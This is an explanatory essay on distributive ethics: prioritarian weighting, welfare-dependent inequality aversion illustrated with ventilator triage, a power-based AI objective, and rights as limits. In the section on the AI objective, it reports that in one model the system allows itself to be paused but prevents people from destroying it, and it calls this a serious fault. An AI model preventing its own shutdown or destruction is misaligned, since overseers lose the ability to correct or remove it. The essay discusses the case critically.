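Cooper and colleagues also calculated what level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual British distribution. Depending on the method, this level was between 5.69 and 6.99, which is 0.46 to 1.76 points below the British average of 7.45. Part of this gap may arise because people tend to overestimate small probabilities. A typical correction for this reduced the gap to between 0.30 and 0.74 points.

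The survey is good evidence that people don't want governments to look only at average life satisfaction, but weaker evidence for prioritarianism. Respondents may have thought that moving from 4 to 6 improves a life more than moving from 6 to 8. If so, even a utilitarian would share some of their caution. The extra caution they showed when choosing for others is harder to explain this way, though they may have been unsure what other people would want.

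When everyone started at about 2, the median respondent would accept a policy that raised the survivors to about 4 only if fewer than about 3% of people died. That limit would make little sense if a life at 2 were no better than death, as one of the survey estimates of the neutral level described earlier implies.

### Should priority rise with abundance?

Multiplying everyone's welfare by ten doesn't change the choices that any of the three prioritarian rules make in the A and B example. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) propose a rule whose choices would change. They start from medical triage, where hospitals often treat the sickest patients first in normal times, but in a crisis many guidelines tell them to treat the patients most likely to survive. Echenique and colleagues therefore want the objective to be close to utilitarian when society is badly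 off, and closer to maximin as society does better.

Simply switching rules at a threshold can lead to a contradiction. Suppose hospitals should maximise average survival in a crisis, when welfare is below 0.4, and use maximin otherwise. One ventilator would double either patient's chance of survival, from 10% to 20% or from 50% to 100%. If they maximise the average, the second patient gets the ventilator and average survival is 0.55, so this was not a crisis and they should have used maximin. If they use maximin, the first patient gets it and the lowest chance is 0.2, so it was a crisis and they should have maximised the average.

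Their solution is to let the level of welfare set the weights gradually. In the simplest version, a policy's score *v* is the number that satisfies:

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest

Suppose there are 100 patients, 20 of them weak and 80 strong, with the same survival chances as before.

| Ventilators | Who gets them first | Expected survivors | Lowest chance of survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
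| 30 | Strong patients | 57 | 10% | 0.388 |
| 30 | Weak patients | 49 | 20% | 0.380 |
| 90 | Strong patients | 83 | 10% | 0.480 |
| 90 | Weak patients | 79 | 20% | 0.497 |

With 30 ventilators, the strong patients come first, and with 90, the weak ones do. This matches the guidelines, but a rule with fixed weights of 0.35 on the lowest chance and 0.65 on the average makes the same two choices, because putting weak patients first saves eight fewer lives in expectation during the crisis and only four fewer when ventilators are plentiful. So the change in hospital practice doesn't by itself show that our concern for the worse off should depend on how well society is doing.

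The proposal also raises a moral worry, because badly off people lose some of their priority just when they are most likely to need it. Echenique and colleagues also work out the opposite case, in which priority falls as welfare rises. One version follows maximin until everyone reaches a certain level and then maximises the sum, which is close to the sufficientarian rule in the A and B example. They suggest that early vaccination programmes, which favoured the most vulnerable people, fit this pattern better.

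### Sharing power instead of welfare

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build aversion to inequality into an objective for AI systems. Their system would estimate how many different goals each person could attain and try to increase that number, an idea inspired by Sen's capability approach. Because the system would not try to find out what people want, it would avoid the problem of people who have learned to want little.

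If someone can reliably attain any one of N goals, their power is I = log₂ N, measured in bits. Someone with two options has one bit, and someone with no choice has none. The power of a group is:

P = −log₂ Σᵢ 2^(−ξIᵢ)

Here ξ, which must be positive, measures aversion to inequality. Since 2^(−ξI) equals N^(−ξ), setting ξ to 1 gives the same ranking of outcomes as the −1/u rule, with the number of attainable goals in place of welfare. If A could attain 2√c goals and B could attain √c, the system would then give A 39% of their resources and B 61%.

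Heitzig and Potham prove that the rule strongly protects a person's last bit of choice. Suppose everyone has one bit. No gain to *k* others can justify taking away one person's bit, as long as *k* is no more than 2^ξ − 1. With ξ at 2, this covers up to three others, but if four others each went from two options to more than four, their gains would outweigh the loss. Protecting one person against a million others would require a ξ of about 20, so the designer has to choose in advance how many people's gains must not outweigh one person's loss.

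If we applied the formula to a changing population, every new person with limited power would lower P. If people who die dropped out of the sum, killing someone would raise P, so the system would have to keep counting the dead as people with no power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics are likely to arise in very large settings.

They derive their results from mathematical models and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach. In one model, the system usually lets a person pause it but prevents the person from destroying it, because its destruction would permanently take power from people who rely on it. Many people would consider that a serious fault.

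### Rights as limits

Unlike a weight, a right rules out certain ways of treating people, and the planner then chooses the best of the remaining options. If people have a right not to be killed, the planner may not replace the person whose lifetime welfare is 400, even if that would increase the sum of √u. Cooper and colleagues likewise think their own figures should never override human rights.

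Parfit considers how far such limits extend. Many people think it wrong to kill one person as a means of saving several others, even if more deaths would be a worse outcome. The victim has a right not to be injured, and killing them uses them as a means. But suppose the wind has blown more manna into some people's laps than into others'. Redistributing it equally doesn't injure anyone or use them as a means. So someone can accept strict limits on killing and still support a lot of redistribution.

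Parfit describes a case that is harder to classify. Everyone is born as one of two twins, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons could transplant one eye from each sighted baby to its twin. He is inclined to think this would be justified. Those who disagree can say that people have a right to keep their organs, and still agree that it would be better if everyone had one eye.

Few rights seem absolute. Temkin asks whether it would be wrong to imprison an innocent man for five minutes to save a million lives. If it wouldn't be, we have to say how much welfare it takes to override a right, and we are again aggregating welfare across people when the stakes are largest.

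Rights against harm also leave most questions about distribution open. The 80/20 division, for example, need not violate anyone's right not to be harmed. A right to a minimum level of welfare would rule out more divisions. If that minimum is 6, B must get at least 36 of the 100 units. But if B's efficiency is 0.01, even all 100 units would give B a welfare of 0.1, so no division could satisfy that right.
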